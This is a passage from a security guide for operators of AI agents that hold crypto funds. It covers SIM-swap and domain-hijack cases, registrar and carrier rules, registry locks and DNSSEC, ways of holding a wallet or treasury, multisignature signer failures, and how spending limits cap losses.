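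On the other hand, 2022 was a very bad year to start from. Krebs on Security (2023) examined the chat channels where criminals sold SIM swaps and found that they had claimed access to T-Mobile's systems more than 100 times that year. Sellers may exaggerate, but even a huge percentage fall from such a year can still leave cases. T-Mobile also does the counting itself, can count only the swaps it knows were fraudulent, and hasn't released the underlying numbers.

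Nobody outside T-Mobile can check the 99% figure. The FBI doesn't break its complaint figures down by carrier, and the FCC decided not to require carriers to submit their records of SIM changes regularly, although EPIC has asked for aggregate reports on fraudulent ones. Complaints to the FBI about all carriers together fell by 52% between 2022 and 2025. That would happen if T-Mobile's customers went from about half of the victims to almost none while complaints about other carriers stayed the same, but it would also happen if every carrier improved moderately.

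T-Mobile has good reasons to improve its security and to advertise it. In 2024 it settled FCC investigations into earlier data breaches by paying a $15.75 million penalty and promising to spend the same amount on security over two years. The $33 million arbitration award became public in March 2025, when the customer's lawyers announced it. According to SlashGear's *There's A Reason T-Mobile Didn't Want Customers To See This Court Document*, the lawyers accused T-Mobile of trying to keep the ruling from the public. Keverenge puts the theft at $38 million rather than $37 million. The theft took place in 2020, so the award is evidence about T-Mobile's old controls and doesn't contradict the claim about its new ones.

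T-Mobile also reports that attempted intrusions into its systems rose 37% over a recent 12-month period. TeleSemana's *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon* (2026) adds that attacks using credentials fell 35%, which the company takes as a sign that attackers are changing their methods. These attacks target the carrier rather than individual numbers, but an intruder deep enough in a carrier's network might read codes sent by text without moving anybody's number. T-Mobile says it kept the state-sponsored group Salt Typhoon away from customers' calls and texts, though TeleSemana notes that the company gives too little detail for outsiders to verify how far the attack got.

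Cases have probably fallen a lot since 2022, though the exact size of the fall is unknown. The fall is also an average over all of T-Mobile's customers, most of whom nobody would pay to target. The operator of an agent with a treasury is a much more attractive victim, and the remaining cases are probably aimed at people like that.

### What the law requires of carriers

The FCC adopted rules against SIM swaps and port-out fraud in November 2023. Under them, carriers have to:

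- use secure methods to confirm a customer's identity before moving a number, and review those methods at least once a year;
- notify the customer of a request before changing the SIM;
- offer every customer, including those on prepaid plans, a free lock against both kinds of move;
- keep employees from seeing a customer's information until they have confirmed who is calling;
- investigate reports of fraud promptly and give the victim documents about it.

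Part of the order took effect on 8 January 2024, but carriers did not have to comply straight away because the FCC had made compliance depend partly on a review of the paperwork burden by the White House's budget office, which ran late. TLP's *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024) explains that in July 2024 the FCC suspended compliance with all of the rules until the review was finished and the FCC had announced a date in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The FCC expected the review to end in late November 2024 at the earliest, and refused the industry's request for a fixed delay until March 2025. Commsrisk's *Delay of New US Rules to Prevent SIM Swap and Port-Out Frauds* called the new controls generally sensible and blamed the bureaucracy for the delay.

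Whether the rules bind carriers in late 2026 depends on that announcement, and an operator shouldn't assume it has appeared. The SIM-change rules belong in paragraph (h) of section 64.2010 in Title 47 of the federal regulations, and the Federal Register will show any compliance date. Carriers can offer locks before the rules take effect, and the three largest already do. Whether the rules are in force therefore matters mostly for smaller carriers and for disputes after a theft.

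An older set of federal rules, *Privacy of Customer Information* (eCFR, June 2026 text), does apply. It requires carriers to take reasonable measures against unauthorised access to customers' records and to authenticate customers before disclosing them. When someone requests call records by phone, a date of birth or home address is not enough to authenticate the customer. But this duty concerns disclosing information, and T-Mobile has argued in court that a criminal who uses a victim's phone line has not caused the carrier to disclose anything.

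Even when they apply, the 2023 rules set only a minimum. The FCC declined to name particular methods because it feared that a fixed list would go out of date or serve as a guide for criminals. Two carriers could therefore both comply but differ greatly in how carefully they check customers' identities. The FCC also rejected a compulsory 24-hour wait before a SIM change as too burdensome. EPIC reasonably answered that the customer would get an email and could approve the change at once, so only people who couldn't read the customer's email would have to wait.

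Since 2020, Australian carriers have had to make an extra identity check before taking over a number from another carrier. Since June 2022, they have also had to use multi-factor checks before high-risk transactions, including SIM swaps. These checks protect even customers who have never heard of a SIM lock, but only if carriers follow the rules. The Australian regulator penalised Telstra, the country's largest carrier, about A$1.5 million for failing to follow them in roughly 168,000 customer interactions.

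Operators in the US can't count on their carrier to cover a loss. EPIC found that victims who sued had largely failed to recover damages, partly because carriers' contracts warn that no security is perfect, and at least one district court has accepted that defense. The T-Mobile customer who won $33 million is an exception, and his award became public about five years after the theft.

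## Domain names and registrars

A domain name, like a phone number, is an entry in other companies' records, and whoever can edit the entry controls everything that relies on it. The entry determines which website visitors reach when they type the name, and which server programs reach when they call the agent at an address under the domain, such as api.example.com. It also determines where mail is delivered, including the reset links for other accounts, as Dana's map showed.

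The Security Alliance (SEAL) is a group of specialists who help crypto projects during attacks. In the year to August 2025, numerous projects asked it for help after a thief had taken their main domain from the registrar (SEAL, 2025). The thieves then got into the projects' email, messages and social media accounts, and the projects often had to give in to their demands or risk losing the data or seeing it published. Even after getting the domain back, the team still had to look for administrator accounts that the intruder might have created elsewhere.

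The agent's own program also looks up domains each time it calls a trading service or a data supplier. CoW Swap, a service that searches for the best price for a crypto trade, lost control of its domain in April 2026. As a precaution, it paused the interface that other programs use, The Block reported that day in *CoW Swap urges users to pause amid domain hijacking* (2026). The lending platform Aave then suspended its connection to CoW Swap, but The Cryptonomist (2026) reports that Aave's own systems were unaffected. An operator can't secure a supplier's domain but can decide in advance what the agent does when a supplier goes offline or warns its users.

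### Who can change where a domain points

When someone opens example.com, their computer sends the name to a *resolver*, a server that looks up names and usually belongs to their internet provider. The resolver queries the registry for .com to find the domain's *nameservers*, the computers that hold its detailed records, such as the numeric address of its website and the server that receives its mail. The resolver then gets the record it needs from one of them.

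| Link in the chain | What it controls | Who can make a change |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller, if the owner bought through one | The owner's account, and requests to the registrar | The owner's sign-in; the reseller's staff |
| Registrar | Requests to the registry | The owner's sign-in; the registrar's staff |
| Registry | Which registrar manages the domain, and which nameservers answer for it | The registrar; the registry's staff |
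| DNS provider, often the registrar itself | The website and mail records on the nameservers | The owner's sign-in; the provider's staff |

Any one of these parties can redirect the domain's visitors and mail. The registrar holds the contract with the owner, so a registry usually takes a problem to the registrar first. ICANN, which coordinates domain names worldwide, adds in its *Framework for Registry Operator to Respond to Security Threats* that a registry may still act if the registrar refuses or doesn't answer. The framework covers domains that threaten other people's security, but a registrar's silence also mattered in the CoW Swap case.

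The padlock in a browser shows that a certificate authority, a company that vouches for websites, issued a certificate to whoever controlled the domain at the time. That could be a hijacker, so the padlock doesn't reveal a hijack.

### Changes made by registrar staff

Steakhouse Financial manages vaults that hold crypto deposits. On 30 March 2026, a support agent at its registrar, OVHcloud, removed the hardware two-factor protection from Steakhouse's account at the request of a caller who was not the owner. The intruder replaced Steakhouse's website with a copy, which was online on and off for about four hours.

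Steakhouse reported no losses. As AMBCrypto's *Steakhouse postmortem reveals DNS hijack caused by registrar 2FA bypass* explains, the vaults run on a blockchain independently of the website, and Steakhouse holds no key that could reach the deposits. Wallet programs such as MetaMask and Phantom also flagged the fake site quickly.

According to MEXC's *Steakhouse Financial Confirms DNS Hijack, Says No User Funds Were Lost* (2026), Steakhouse's team saw a notice at 08:47 UTC that someone had changed the email address on its account with its registrar, OVHcloud, and contacted the company at once. Only OVHcloud could freeze the account, so the team couldn't prevent a fake site from appearing about 72 minutes later, at about 09:59. The team didn't regain the account until 12:56.

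The intruder had also asked to transfer the domain to another company. ICANN's rules allow five days before such a transfer goes through, and Steakhouse cancelled it in that time. Steakhouse has since moved to a registrar that supports security keys and stronger locks, and it now monitors its domains continuously. The partner in charge of operations apologised and said that spotting this risk had been his job.

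In *The .fi Files*, web3secnews describes a case of its own in which a faster registrar made the difference. The registrar emailed to say it had approved a change of address that the team had never requested. Someone saw the email within 30 seconds and phoned, and ten minutes later the registrar had locked the account. web3secnews sells domain monitoring and so has a reason to tell stories about fast alerts, but the contrast with Steakhouse's four hours is plausible, since both teams noticed quickly.

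Several other companies have lost domains in similar ways. GAIB, a company that combines AI and crypto, lost its domain in March 2026 after someone deceived a person with power over it, according to The Defiant. Of the companies in published domain cases, GAIB is probably the most similar to an agent's operator. In November 2026 Across Protocol, which moves crypto between blockchains, said that an attacker had deceived its registrar, Namecheap. EconoTimes' *Across Says Attack Targeting Namecheap Led to Domain Takeover* (2026) reports that Across shut its website while it secured the domain and promised to compensate users.

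Organizations outside crypto are targets too. mrtd's *GoDaddy Handed a 27-Year-Old Domain to a Stranger* retells a report by The Register about a Pennsylvania nonprofit that lost a domain from its GoDaddy account despite two-factor sign-in and a domain lock. Both protections apply to people who sign in as the customer, but the registrar's own staff can work around them.

### False documents at the .fi registry

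CoW Swap bought cow.fi through Amazon's Route 53 service. Amazon doesn't register .fi names itself, so it used the registrar Gandi, which dealt with Traficom, the Finnish agency that runs .fi. On 14 April 2026, an impostor obtained the domain through this chain.

CoW DAO, the organisation behind CoW Swap, wrote in a post-mortem quoted by Domain Name Wire that Traficom accepted false identity documents and opened a dispute with the registrar, Gandi. According to CoW DAO, Gandi did not respond and the impostor gained the domain. *CIP-86* (2026), CoW DAO's later proposal to compensate victims, describes Gandi as the company the attackers exploited and doesn't mention Traficom.

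Both accounts can be right, since a reply from Gandi might have stopped what Traficom had started. But CoW DAO wrote both, and it has an interest in how readers divide the blame, because the proposal also asks for authority to take legal action over the hijack.

The attackers controlled the domain for about four and a half hours, and CoW Swap had it back with stronger protection after about 26 hours. The lowest estimate of the loss is about $500,000, and CoW DAO's own estimate is about $1.2 million. The estimates differ partly because the malicious program that took the tokens was running on several websites at once. The blockchain records which wallets lost money to the program, but not which site their owners had visited.

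CoW DAO denied responsibility but paid voluntarily. Its members voted 96.6% in favor of grants of up to the full loss. Victims had to apply within a month of the hijack, prove their identity, and show that they or a linked wallet had used CoW Swap before. Anyone who had given away a private key or seed phrase was ineligible.

Eight months earlier, a SEAL advisory had recommended Route 53 but warned that Amazon registers only some domain endings itself and passes others to companies such as Gandi. A strong sign-in at Amazon did not protect CoW Swap, because neither the registrar nor the registry required it. An operator who buys through a reseller also needs to know who the registrar is.

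### Compromises inside the registrar

Aerodrome and Velodrome, two crypto exchanges, lost control of their domains to attackers on 21 November 2025. MEXC (2025) reports that the exchanges' teams blamed an internal compromise at the registrar NameSilo. It also reports that users lost $700,000 and that the attackers removed DNSSEC. Halborn (2025), a blockchain security firm, attributes the attack to an insider at NameSilo and puts the loss at over $1 million.

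The exchanges managed their domains through a service called 3DNS, which, unusually, required several people to approve a change. According to the teams' preliminary findings, the attackers bypassed this control. The approvals covered only requests from the exchanges, so a change made inside the registrar did not need them. Any approval scheme has the same weakness if another company can make the change without approval.

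The two exchanges had suffered a similar attack in 2023, according to The Block's *Top DEXs Aerodrome, Velodrome hit with front-end compromise* (2025). This time they directed users to copies of their sites at addresses that didn't depend on the stolen domains. Blockaid, a security company, says that the records changed at 20:11 UTC and that it noticed suspicious transactions 80 minutes later, at 21:31.

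KrebsOnSecurity reported an earlier case at GoDaddy, in which someone deceived an employee. In a statement quoted in the report, GoDaddy said that someone had made the change through an internal employee account and that five other customers might have been affected. Those customers could not have seen the risk in their own settings.

The most recent wave of domain hijacks came in autumn 2026. CircleID's *DNS Hijacking Campaign Targets 12 Cryptocurrency Sites as Registrar-Level Compromise Investigated* reports that operators of the affected sites blamed a compromise involving Vercel Domains and Name.com. Basis Desk's *Name.com Probes Domain Hijacks Targeting 10 DeFi Front Ends* (2026), an AI-generated article, says that the hosting company Vercel confirmed ten affected domains and had restored control of them by 2 November, while Name.com was still investigating. Many developers buy a domain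 from the company that hosts their site because it takes one click. An operator who does this may have a single sign-in protecting both the agent's server and its domain, and may depend on a registrar they have never dealt with.

### Accounts that nobody had claimed

In July 2024 at least a dozen organisations, most of them in crypto, lost control of domains registered with Squarespace. They included Compound Finance and Pendle Finance. Squarespace had bought about 10 million domains from Google a year earlier and was still moving them to its own system. Many owners had never set up their new accounts.

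Researchers from MetaMask and the investment firm Paradigm thought the cause was that Squarespace had not checked whether a person setting up one of the waiting accounts owned the email address attached to it (KrebsOnSecurity, 2024). Squarespace disagreed. In its post-mortem, the company blamed a weakness in signing in through another company's account, said it had fixed it within hours, and reported no evidence that unverified email addresses had played a part.

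Squarespace had access logs that the researchers lacked, but it also had a reason to reassure its customers. The two sides also disagree about Google Workspace, the email and documents service that some of these customers had bought with their domains. The researchers warned that Squarespace, as the new reseller, could get into their Workspace accounts. Squarespace said that it handled only the billing.

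The researchers' advice is good for operators whichever account is correct. They recommended finding out which email addresses had access to the domain, removing those nobody needed, turning on multi-factor sign-in, and switching off the reseller's access to Workspace. They wrote that most teams didn't know these accounts existed. The person on file might be a billing contact who had left five years before.

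### How DNSSEC limited the harm at eth.limo

eth.limo lets an ordinary browser open websites whose names end in .eth, of which there are about two million. On 17 April 2026, three days after the CoW Swap hijack, staff at its registrar, easyDNS, let an impostor through account recovery. The next morning the impostor pointed the domain at different nameservers, and easyDNS restored the account about five and a half hours later. eth.limo knows of no user who lost anything, and DNSSEC is probably the main reason.

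DNSSEC works in three steps:

1. The DNS provider signs the domain's records with a private key.
2. The registry publishes a fingerprint of the matching public key, called a DS record.
3. A resolver that checks DNSSEC compares the signatures with the fingerprint, and returns an error if they don't match.

The impostor had changed the nameservers but not the fingerprint, and had no signing key, so resolvers that check DNSSEC returned errors. Many visitors got a broken site when they might have got a fake one. eth.limo (2026) says this "likely reduced" the harm, since some resolvers don't check signatures.

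Certificate authorities were a second barrier, because since 15 March 2026 their rules have required them to check DNSSEC before issuing a certificate. An authority that followed the rules would also have got an error. eth.limo and the security firm Coinspect searched the public logs of new certificates and found none from the hijack. Without a certificate, the wrong server would have triggered a browser warning for anyone who reached it.

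The new rule helps only domains that use DNSSEC. The intruder at Steakhouse obtained certificates within minutes, two weeks after the rule took effect, so Steakhouse's domain either had no DNSSEC or had lost it by then.

In *Hijacking of eth.limo*, a note to a mailing list for DNS server operators, Bortzmeyer (2026) remarks that the hijacker could have changed the DNSSEC fingerprint too but forgot. Whoever controls the registrar account can normally replace or remove the fingerprint, and Aerodrome's attackers did remove DNSSEC. DNSSEC therefore protected eth.limo partly because the attacker made a mistake, which operators shouldn't count on happening again.

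easyDNS published its own account, in which its chief executive, Mark Jeftovic, admitted that the company had "screwed up". He called it the first successful attack of this kind on a customer in 28 years, as Parameter reports. easyDNS is moving eth.limo to Domainsure, an affiliated service that offers no account recovery at all.

### What each control would have done

These judgments follow from the published accounts, and nobody has tested them.

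| Control | Steakhouse | CoW Swap | eth.limo | Aerodrome and Velodrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registrar without manual recovery | Would have closed the route that failed | No help, since the registry accepted the documents | Would have closed the route that failed | No help against an insider |
| Registry lock | Would have blocked the transfer and new nameservers, but not edits to existing records | Might have helped, if the lock also covered disputes | Would probably have blocked the new nameservers | Depends on whether NameSilo alone could lift it |
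| DNSSEC | Weak, since the intruder held the account | Weak, for the same reason | Did limit the harm | Attackers removed it |
| Separate DNS provider, with no other change | No help | No help | No help | No help |

No control has a good answer in every column. Registry lock and a registrar without manual recovery come closest, and they cover different failures.

If a registrar has no manual recovery, a caller cannot talk an employee into handing over someone else's account. The drawback is that an operator who gets locked out could lose both the website and email, so the operator needs to have spare keys and passwords in place beforehand. The evidence for Domainsure's protection is easyDNS's description of it, so a customer should ask whether staff have no way to reset an account or are only instructed not to.

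MarkMonitor, a registrar for large companies, instead requires legal documents before it makes changes. This is slower and suits a company with a lawyer better than a developer working alone. False documents got past the .fi registry, so the protection depends on how well people check them.

A **registry lock** differs from the ordinary lock that many registrars offer. The registrar applies the ordinary lock, and the customer or the registrar's staff can remove it. The registry applies a registry lock and won't change the domain until it has carried out a separate manual check. *Keeping your domain name secure*, the British government's guidance for .gov.uk domains, explains that a registry lock blocks deletion, transfer, and changes to the nameservers or the DNSSEC fingerprint, so it makes up for the main weakness of DNSSEC.

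The lock doesn't cover the individual website and mail records at the DNS provider. This makes daily work easier, but it leaves the sign-in at that provider as the weakest point of a locked domain.

A registry lock helps protect against an impostor who deceives a registrar, because the impostor must also get past a second procedure and the registry has named contacts to ring. Raiders overstates this protection in *Registrar Security & Registry Locks*, part of SEAL's security handbook, by saying that the lock makes deceiving a registrar "completely ineffective". In the .gov.uk procedure, the registrar collects the names of the people who may approve a change and asks them for permission, so its staff still take part. Domain Name Wire also raises the possibility that a registry that accepted false documents might be fooled about its lock.

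Registry lock is free for .gov.uk names. For other endings it usually costs extra and requires paperwork, and some endings and registrars don't offer it. CoW DAO said it couldn't get a registry lock through Route 53 before the hijack, although the domain has one now. Domain Name Wire found in October 2025 that 70% of top domains used one, which suggests that large companies think it is worth the trouble. The operator has to keep the approved contacts current, because a lock that only a former colleague can lift will block the next legitimate change.

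**DNSSEC** is free at many DNS providers and often takes only a few minutes to turn on. A mistake can make the domain unreachable, most often when the owner changes DNS providers and leaves the old key's fingerprint at the registry. DNSSEC is still worth having, because it worked at eth.limo and certificate authorities now check it.

Using **separate companies for registration and DNS** still lets an attacker redirect the website by breaking into either account, because the registrar can replace the nameservers and the DNS provider can edit the records on them. web3secnews argues instead that the attacker would have to break into both. Under Büttner and Gruschka's rule for alternatives, the domain gets the lower of the two accounts' scores, so a split can lower its score. The split helps once a registry lock is in place, because the registrar's staff then can't easily change the nameservers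 and the operator can choose a DNS provider for its strong sign-in.

The nameservers have domains of their own, as the British guidance points out. If example.com uses a nameserver called ns1.provider.net, whoever takes over provider.net can affect example.com, so the provider's domain needs a registry lock as well. An operator can check for the lock from outside, as they can for their own domain.

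**A separate recovery address** keeps the damage from a hijack from spreading, though it would not have prevented any of these. If the registrar account uses an address at the domain it manages, a hijack also cuts the owner off from warnings and reset links. Raiders recommends a second domain, registered with a different company and used only to manage the first. That adds an annual fee and another mailbox, and the second domain needs the same renewals and protection. For a small operator, an inbox at a large email provider with two security keys is probably as safe and easier to maintain. The same inbox can serve as the reset address for the agent's social account and wallet provider.

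**Change alerts** cost little and gave Steakhouse its 72 minutes. In 2019, ICANN advised domain owners to monitor their registry entries, nameserver records, public certificate logs, and DNSSEC validation failures. Alerts should go to an inbox and a phone that don't depend on the domain. The operator also needs the registrar's emergency number to act quickly on an alert.

### Choosing a registrar and checking the domain

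SEAL advises projects to move valuable domains away from consumer-focused registrars, and names MarkMonitor, Route 53 and Cloudflare as better choices. It bases this advice on cases it has handled, and no registrar publishes how often its staff give a domain to the wrong person. Cloudflare's registrar requires customers to use Cloudflare's other services, so it doesn't suit an operator who wants registration and DNS at different companies. Either arrangement can be sound, but a single account that controls both needs as much protection as two separate accounts would together.

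The public record of a domain shows a good deal about its protection. Raiders recommends RDAP, the modern replacement for the older WHOIS lookup, which many registries offer on a web page. An operator can work through the following checks in an hour:

1. Find the registrar in the RDAP record. If it isn't the company that sends the bill, there is a reseller in the chain, and the operator needs the support details of both.
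2. Read the status codes. Codes that begin with "client" come from the registrar. A registry lock shows as codes that begin with "server", such as "server transfer prohibited" and "server update prohibited".
3. Ask the registrar who receives notices from the registry about a dispute over the domain, and how soon they answer. CoW Swap's domain was lost, by its own account, while such a notice went unanswered.
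4. Remove former staff and old billing contacts from the registrar and DNS accounts.
5. Delete records that point to services the agent no longer uses, because an outsider may be able to claim the abandoned address.
6. Check the expiry date, automatic renewal, and the payment card.

An owner can also lose a domain without an attack, by letting its registration expire. For most general endings, such as .com, Raiders gives owners about 45 days after expiry to renew at the normal price, then 30 days at ten times that price or more. About five days later, anyone can register the name. The website can stop working on the first day after expiry. Country endings such as .fi have their own timetables. Paying for several years at once, up to ten for most endings, means fewer renewals that an expired payment card could disrupt.

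SEAL's checklist for domain owners also includes regularly confirming that the locks are still active. A registry lock, like a carrier's lock, is easy to forget to turn back on after a change.

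## Wallet providers, custodians and the power to sign

On 29 October 2026, thieves moved about $6.3 billion out of Binance, the largest crypto exchange. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published hours later, reported no evidence that any private key had leaked. The thieves had got into an internal system and submitted their own withdrawals, which Binance's wallets then signed. As with the Grok-linked wallet, anyone who could get a transfer signed didn't need the key. The ways of holding an agent's money differ in who can get a transfer signed.

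### Six ways to hold the money

| Form | Who can move funds | Who can change the rules | Whose compromise is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key on the operator's machine or server | Anyone with a copy of the key | Nobody, because there are no enforced rules | One machine, one backup or one person |
| Provider's wallet with a spending policy | Any program with the API key, within the policy | Whoever signs in to the provider's dashboard; the provider's staff | The API key, up to the limit; the dashboard or the provider, for everything |
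| Key split among parties | Enough of the parties acting together | Usually whoever administers the service | Enough of the parties, or one login that can instruct them all |
| Multisignature wallet | Enough signers, for example two of three | The same number of signers | Enough signers, or one screen that they all trust |
| Regulated custodian | The custodian, on instructions from named people | The custodian's staff, at the request of named people | The custodian's signing system, or enough of the named people |
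| Card or bank account | Anyone with the card details, up to its limit; anyone who can sign in to the account | The account's administrator; the bank's staff | The card, up to its limit; the administrator, for the balance |

Keeping the key on the operator's own machine is the simplest arrangement and the least protected, because anyone who copies the key can spend until the money is gone. Rekt News' *Blockchain Security Brief* (2026) reports that researchers found hundreds of control panels for OpenClaw, the personal agent software, open to the internet with no sign-in, as well as API keys stored in plain text. A wallet key stored the same way would have been just as easy to steal.

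A hardware wallet, a small device that stores the key and signs transactions internally, keeps the key away from malware but doesn't protect an owner who trusts the wrong person. Rekt News describes one user who lost about $282 million in January 2026 to someone posing as IT support. The newsletter also counts 72 verified physical assaults on crypto holders in 2025. A robber can force someone who controls all the funds alone to transfer them, but gains much less if transfers also need a colleague's approval and a two-day wait.

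Splitting a key means that several computers each hold a share of it and produce a signature together without ever assembling the whole key. A multisignature wallet also requires several parties to approve, but the blockchain itself enforces the rule, for example by checking that two of three signers have approved, and anyone can look up the rule. With a split key, the blockchain receives one ordinary signature, so the operator has to trust the provider about how many parties took part. If one share sits on the agent's server and the provider uses the other whenever the server requests a signature, anyone who gets into the server can spend, and the split has added little. It is therefore useful to ask the provider what conditions must be met before each share is used.

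A regulated custodian usually has to keep customers' assets apart from its own and submit to audits. This gives the customer a better legal claim if something goes wrong, but it doesn't prevent theft. Custodians tend to be slow and to check instructions by hand, which makes them better suited to holding savings than to making daily payments.

An agent needs some money it can spend at any hour without a person's approval, and the rest should be hard to move. None of the six options suits both jobs, so most operators with more than a few thousand dollars should keep a small spending wallet or card for the agent, and a *treasury* in a multisignature wallet or with a custodian that the agent can't instruct.

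### Signers who approved the wrong thing

Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, kept a large reserve of ether in a multisignature wallet that ran on software from Safe. In February 2025, Bybit's signers approved what their screens showed as a routine transfer. The transaction actually gave the attackers control of the wallet, and they took about $1.5 billion.

After the Bybit theft, the wallet provider Safe at first found no sign of unauthorised access to its systems, according to reporting quoted in Schneier's *North Korean Hackers Steal $1.5B in Cryptocurrency*. DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* reports that the security firm Sygnia then traced the malicious code to Safe's infrastructure, and that Safe confirmed this. Attackers had compromised a Safe developer's machine. Safe rebuilt its infrastructure and replaced all its credentials. If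 a provider says on the first day that its systems are clean, the operator should still keep the agent paused a little longer.

Bybit fairly stressed that two outside firms had found no compromise of its own systems, but the signers worked for Bybit. An analyst, Fierman, told Communications of the ACM that they had approved the transaction without checking its full details on their hardware device, a check that didn't depend on Safe's website. Requiring several signatures helps only if the signers look at different things. Three people reading the same altered web page amount to one check, and each may assume that the others have looked more carefully.

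Drift, a crypto derivatives exchange on the Solana blockchain, lost money in a related way on 1 April 2026. Drift (2026) puts users' losses at about $295 million; early reports put them at $285 million. The analytics company TRM Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), found no fault in the exchange's code that would explain the theft. It blamed outsiders who had deceived some of the signers into approving hidden instructions in advance. It also blamed Drift's move of its Security Council, the group with administrative power over the exchange, to a new arrangement without a *timelock*. TRM called this enforced wait between an approval and its taking effect the "last line of defense". The forensic firm Mandiant, which Drift hired, attributed the theft to a North Korean group.

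Drift then published a list of changes for its relaunch:

- Every signer uses a device reserved for signing.
- Signers confirm what a transaction does outside the main signing screen before they approve it.
- Every critical administrative change waits behind a timelock, with live alerts so that people can spot an odd proposal before it takes effect.
- Signers can no longer use a Solana feature that keeps a signed approval valid indefinitely.
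- Only people who need to know learn who the signers are.

Drift had good reason to look thorough after losing its customers' money, and in June it was still preparing to reopen, so its measures have no track record yet. But they address each problem TRM identified, and the second would also have helped at Bybit. *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, advises companies more broadly to treat high-risk approvals, access and hiring as core security matters.

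A small operator can copy most of the list for free. The treasury behind an agent has only one routine transaction, a refill of a known amount to a known address. Signers can agree in writing to approve that refill only after reading the amount and address on their own hardware devices, and to refuse anything else unless the team planned it on a call beforehand. Changes to the wallet's signers or rules deserve the most suspicion because they can put the whole balance at risk, not just the amount of one payment.

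### Infected devices at Step Finance and Binance

Step Finance ran a dashboard for Solana users. On 31 January 2026 thieves emptied its treasury and fee wallets after compromising its executives' devices. The company had paid for audits of its code and ran a bug bounty, but according to Rekt News the authority to sign was on the infected laptops.

Early reports put Step Finance's loss at $27.3 million, which seems to count only the 261,854 SOL that left the treasury. Halborn (2026) says about $30 million. The company's own figure, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *$40 million worth of crypto stolen from Step Finance* (2026), is about $40 million. It recovered roughly $4.7 million, mostly in tokens with built-in protections that ordinary coins lack. Step Finance closed within a month, along with its news site and a sister trading platform. Its token had fallen by 97%, according to Poddar's *Solana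 DeFi platform Step Finance shuts down after hack* (2026).

Halborn thinks cold wallets, whose keys stay offline, might have prevented the Step Finance theft. They probably would have reduced it if the executives had kept only working funds within reach of their everyday computers. Step Finance said only that the attack method was well known, so outsiders can't tell which habit made the theft possible. Most operators of small projects sign transactions on the same laptop they use for email, and a cheap second computer used only for signing keeps the two separate.

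Binance's loss began on engineers' computers too. According to the company's preliminary account, summarised in EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), intruders tampered with a developer's software download in June and compromised another engineer's work computer during a fake recruitment process in September. On 20 October they used a compromised computer and Binance's internal AI tools to reach the devices of two wallet engineers. One device held a credential that let them place their own program inside the company's systems, and the withdrawals then bypassed the usual process. Five wallets sent out 233 million XRP tokens in four minutes.

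In June, Binance had noticed unusual activity, replaced the affected device and changed the associated credentials, but information about the engineer and colleagues had already leaked. After the theft, Binance rebuilt the wallet system and the AI tools, replaced devices, and said it would invite independent experts to review its findings. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft.

Binance's security budget is far larger than any agent operator's, so operators should be modest about their ability to prevent such intrusions and care more about limits. The credential that mattered was for deploying software, and nobody would have listed it as a way to move money. Dana, the invented operator from the mapping example, should check whether anyone who can put new code on her server can also get a transfer signed. If her team uses an AI assistant that can reach colleagues' machines, she should include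 it in the account access graph too.

### What Coinbase's support staff could reach

In May 2025 Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support agents to copy customers' data. Coinbase stated in *Protecting Our Customers* (2025) that the agents had exposed no passwords, private keys or funds and had not touched accounts at Coinbase Prime, its service for institutions. It refused to pay a $20 million ransom and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to arrests and convictions. It also promised to reimburse customers whom the criminals had tricked into sending money. Fortune (2025) reported an expected cost of $180 million to $400 million.

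The stolen records didn't give criminals access to Coinbase's vaults, but they helped them pose convincingly as Coinbase staff (Fortune, 2025). Some of the support agents worked for contractors, including TaskUs, which denies the negligence alleged in a class action. Coinbase's own monitoring detected the improper access, according to its *Notice of Data Breach*. Rekt News reports that in early 2026 Coinbase confirmed that another contractor had improperly looked at the records of about 30 customers.

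Coinbase had separated the power to see an account from the power to move its money, so the bribed agents could not move funds themselves. Their information was still useful because customers can move their own money and be tricked into doing so. An operator that uses a custodian therefore still carries part of the risk through its own team, and the rule about never acting on an incoming call covers that part. An operator can also ask a custodian whether outside contractors handle support, and whether any support employee can change a withdrawal address, a limit or a list of named people. If support staff can change those settings, a similar breach could lead directly to the loss of funds.

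### When the product itself fails

Some losses involve no deceived or bribed person. Fortune (2026) reported in August that thieves took about $116 million from owners of Coldcard, a hardware wallet made by Coinkite. Some of the recovery phrases that the devices generated were guessable, so thieves could take funds without physical access to a device. Coinkite urged everyone who had created a wallet on a Coldcard to move their money. In December 2025, someone published a malicious version of Trust Wallet's browser extension, and users lost $7 million. Asianet Newsable's *Binance's CZ Says Trust Wallet Will Refund $7M After Security Hack* reports that Trust Wallet's owner promised to repay them in full and suspected an insider.

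The owners were not careless in either case. A two-of-three multisignature wallet with each key on a different manufacturer's device would stay secure despite a fault like Coldcard's, because an attacker who guessed one key would still need a second. This setup is a modest extra cost for a treasury of several hundred thousand dollars, but too much trouble for a $200 allowance.

Fortune also cites TRM Labs' count of 207 attacks on crypto in six months of 2026, the most in any half-year, with losses of about $972 million. Losses in the first half of 2025 were $2.3 billion, roughly two-thirds of it from Bybit. Binance's loss in October was more than six times the 2026 half-year total. Yearly figures for stolen crypto therefore depend mostly on whether one huge theft happened, and they are a poor guide to the risk for a wallet with $10,000 in it.

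### How much a takeover can cost

A spending limit lets the operator calculate the most an intruder could take. Suppose Dana keeps $400,000 in a treasury and $10,000 in her agent's wallet, and the wallet's policy allows $2,000 per calendar day. An intruder gets into the agent's server at 18:00, and Dana cuts off access at 06:42 the next morning. The wallet can send $2,000 before midnight and another $2,000 after it, so she loses at most $4,000.

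In general, the largest loss is one daily limit plus another for each midnight the takeover crosses, up to the wallet's balance. Emptying Dana's wallet would take five daily limits, which means crossing four midnights and keeping access for at least 72 hours. A limit on any 24-hour period is better than one that resets at midnight, because it would hold the same takeover to $2,000.

The result depends heavily on what else the stolen login can do:

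| Powers of the stolen login | Most that can leave in 12 hours 42 minutes |
|---|---|
| Spend, with a limit over any 24 hours | $2,000 |
| Spend, with a limit that resets at midnight | $4,000 |
| Spend, and raise the limit after a 48-hour wait | $4,000 |
| Spend, and raise the limit at once | $10,000 |
| Spend, raise the limit at once, and draw on the treasury | $410,000 |

The calculation holds only if the limit counts everything that can drain the wallet:

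- It has to cover every token the wallet holds, including ones that strangers have sent.
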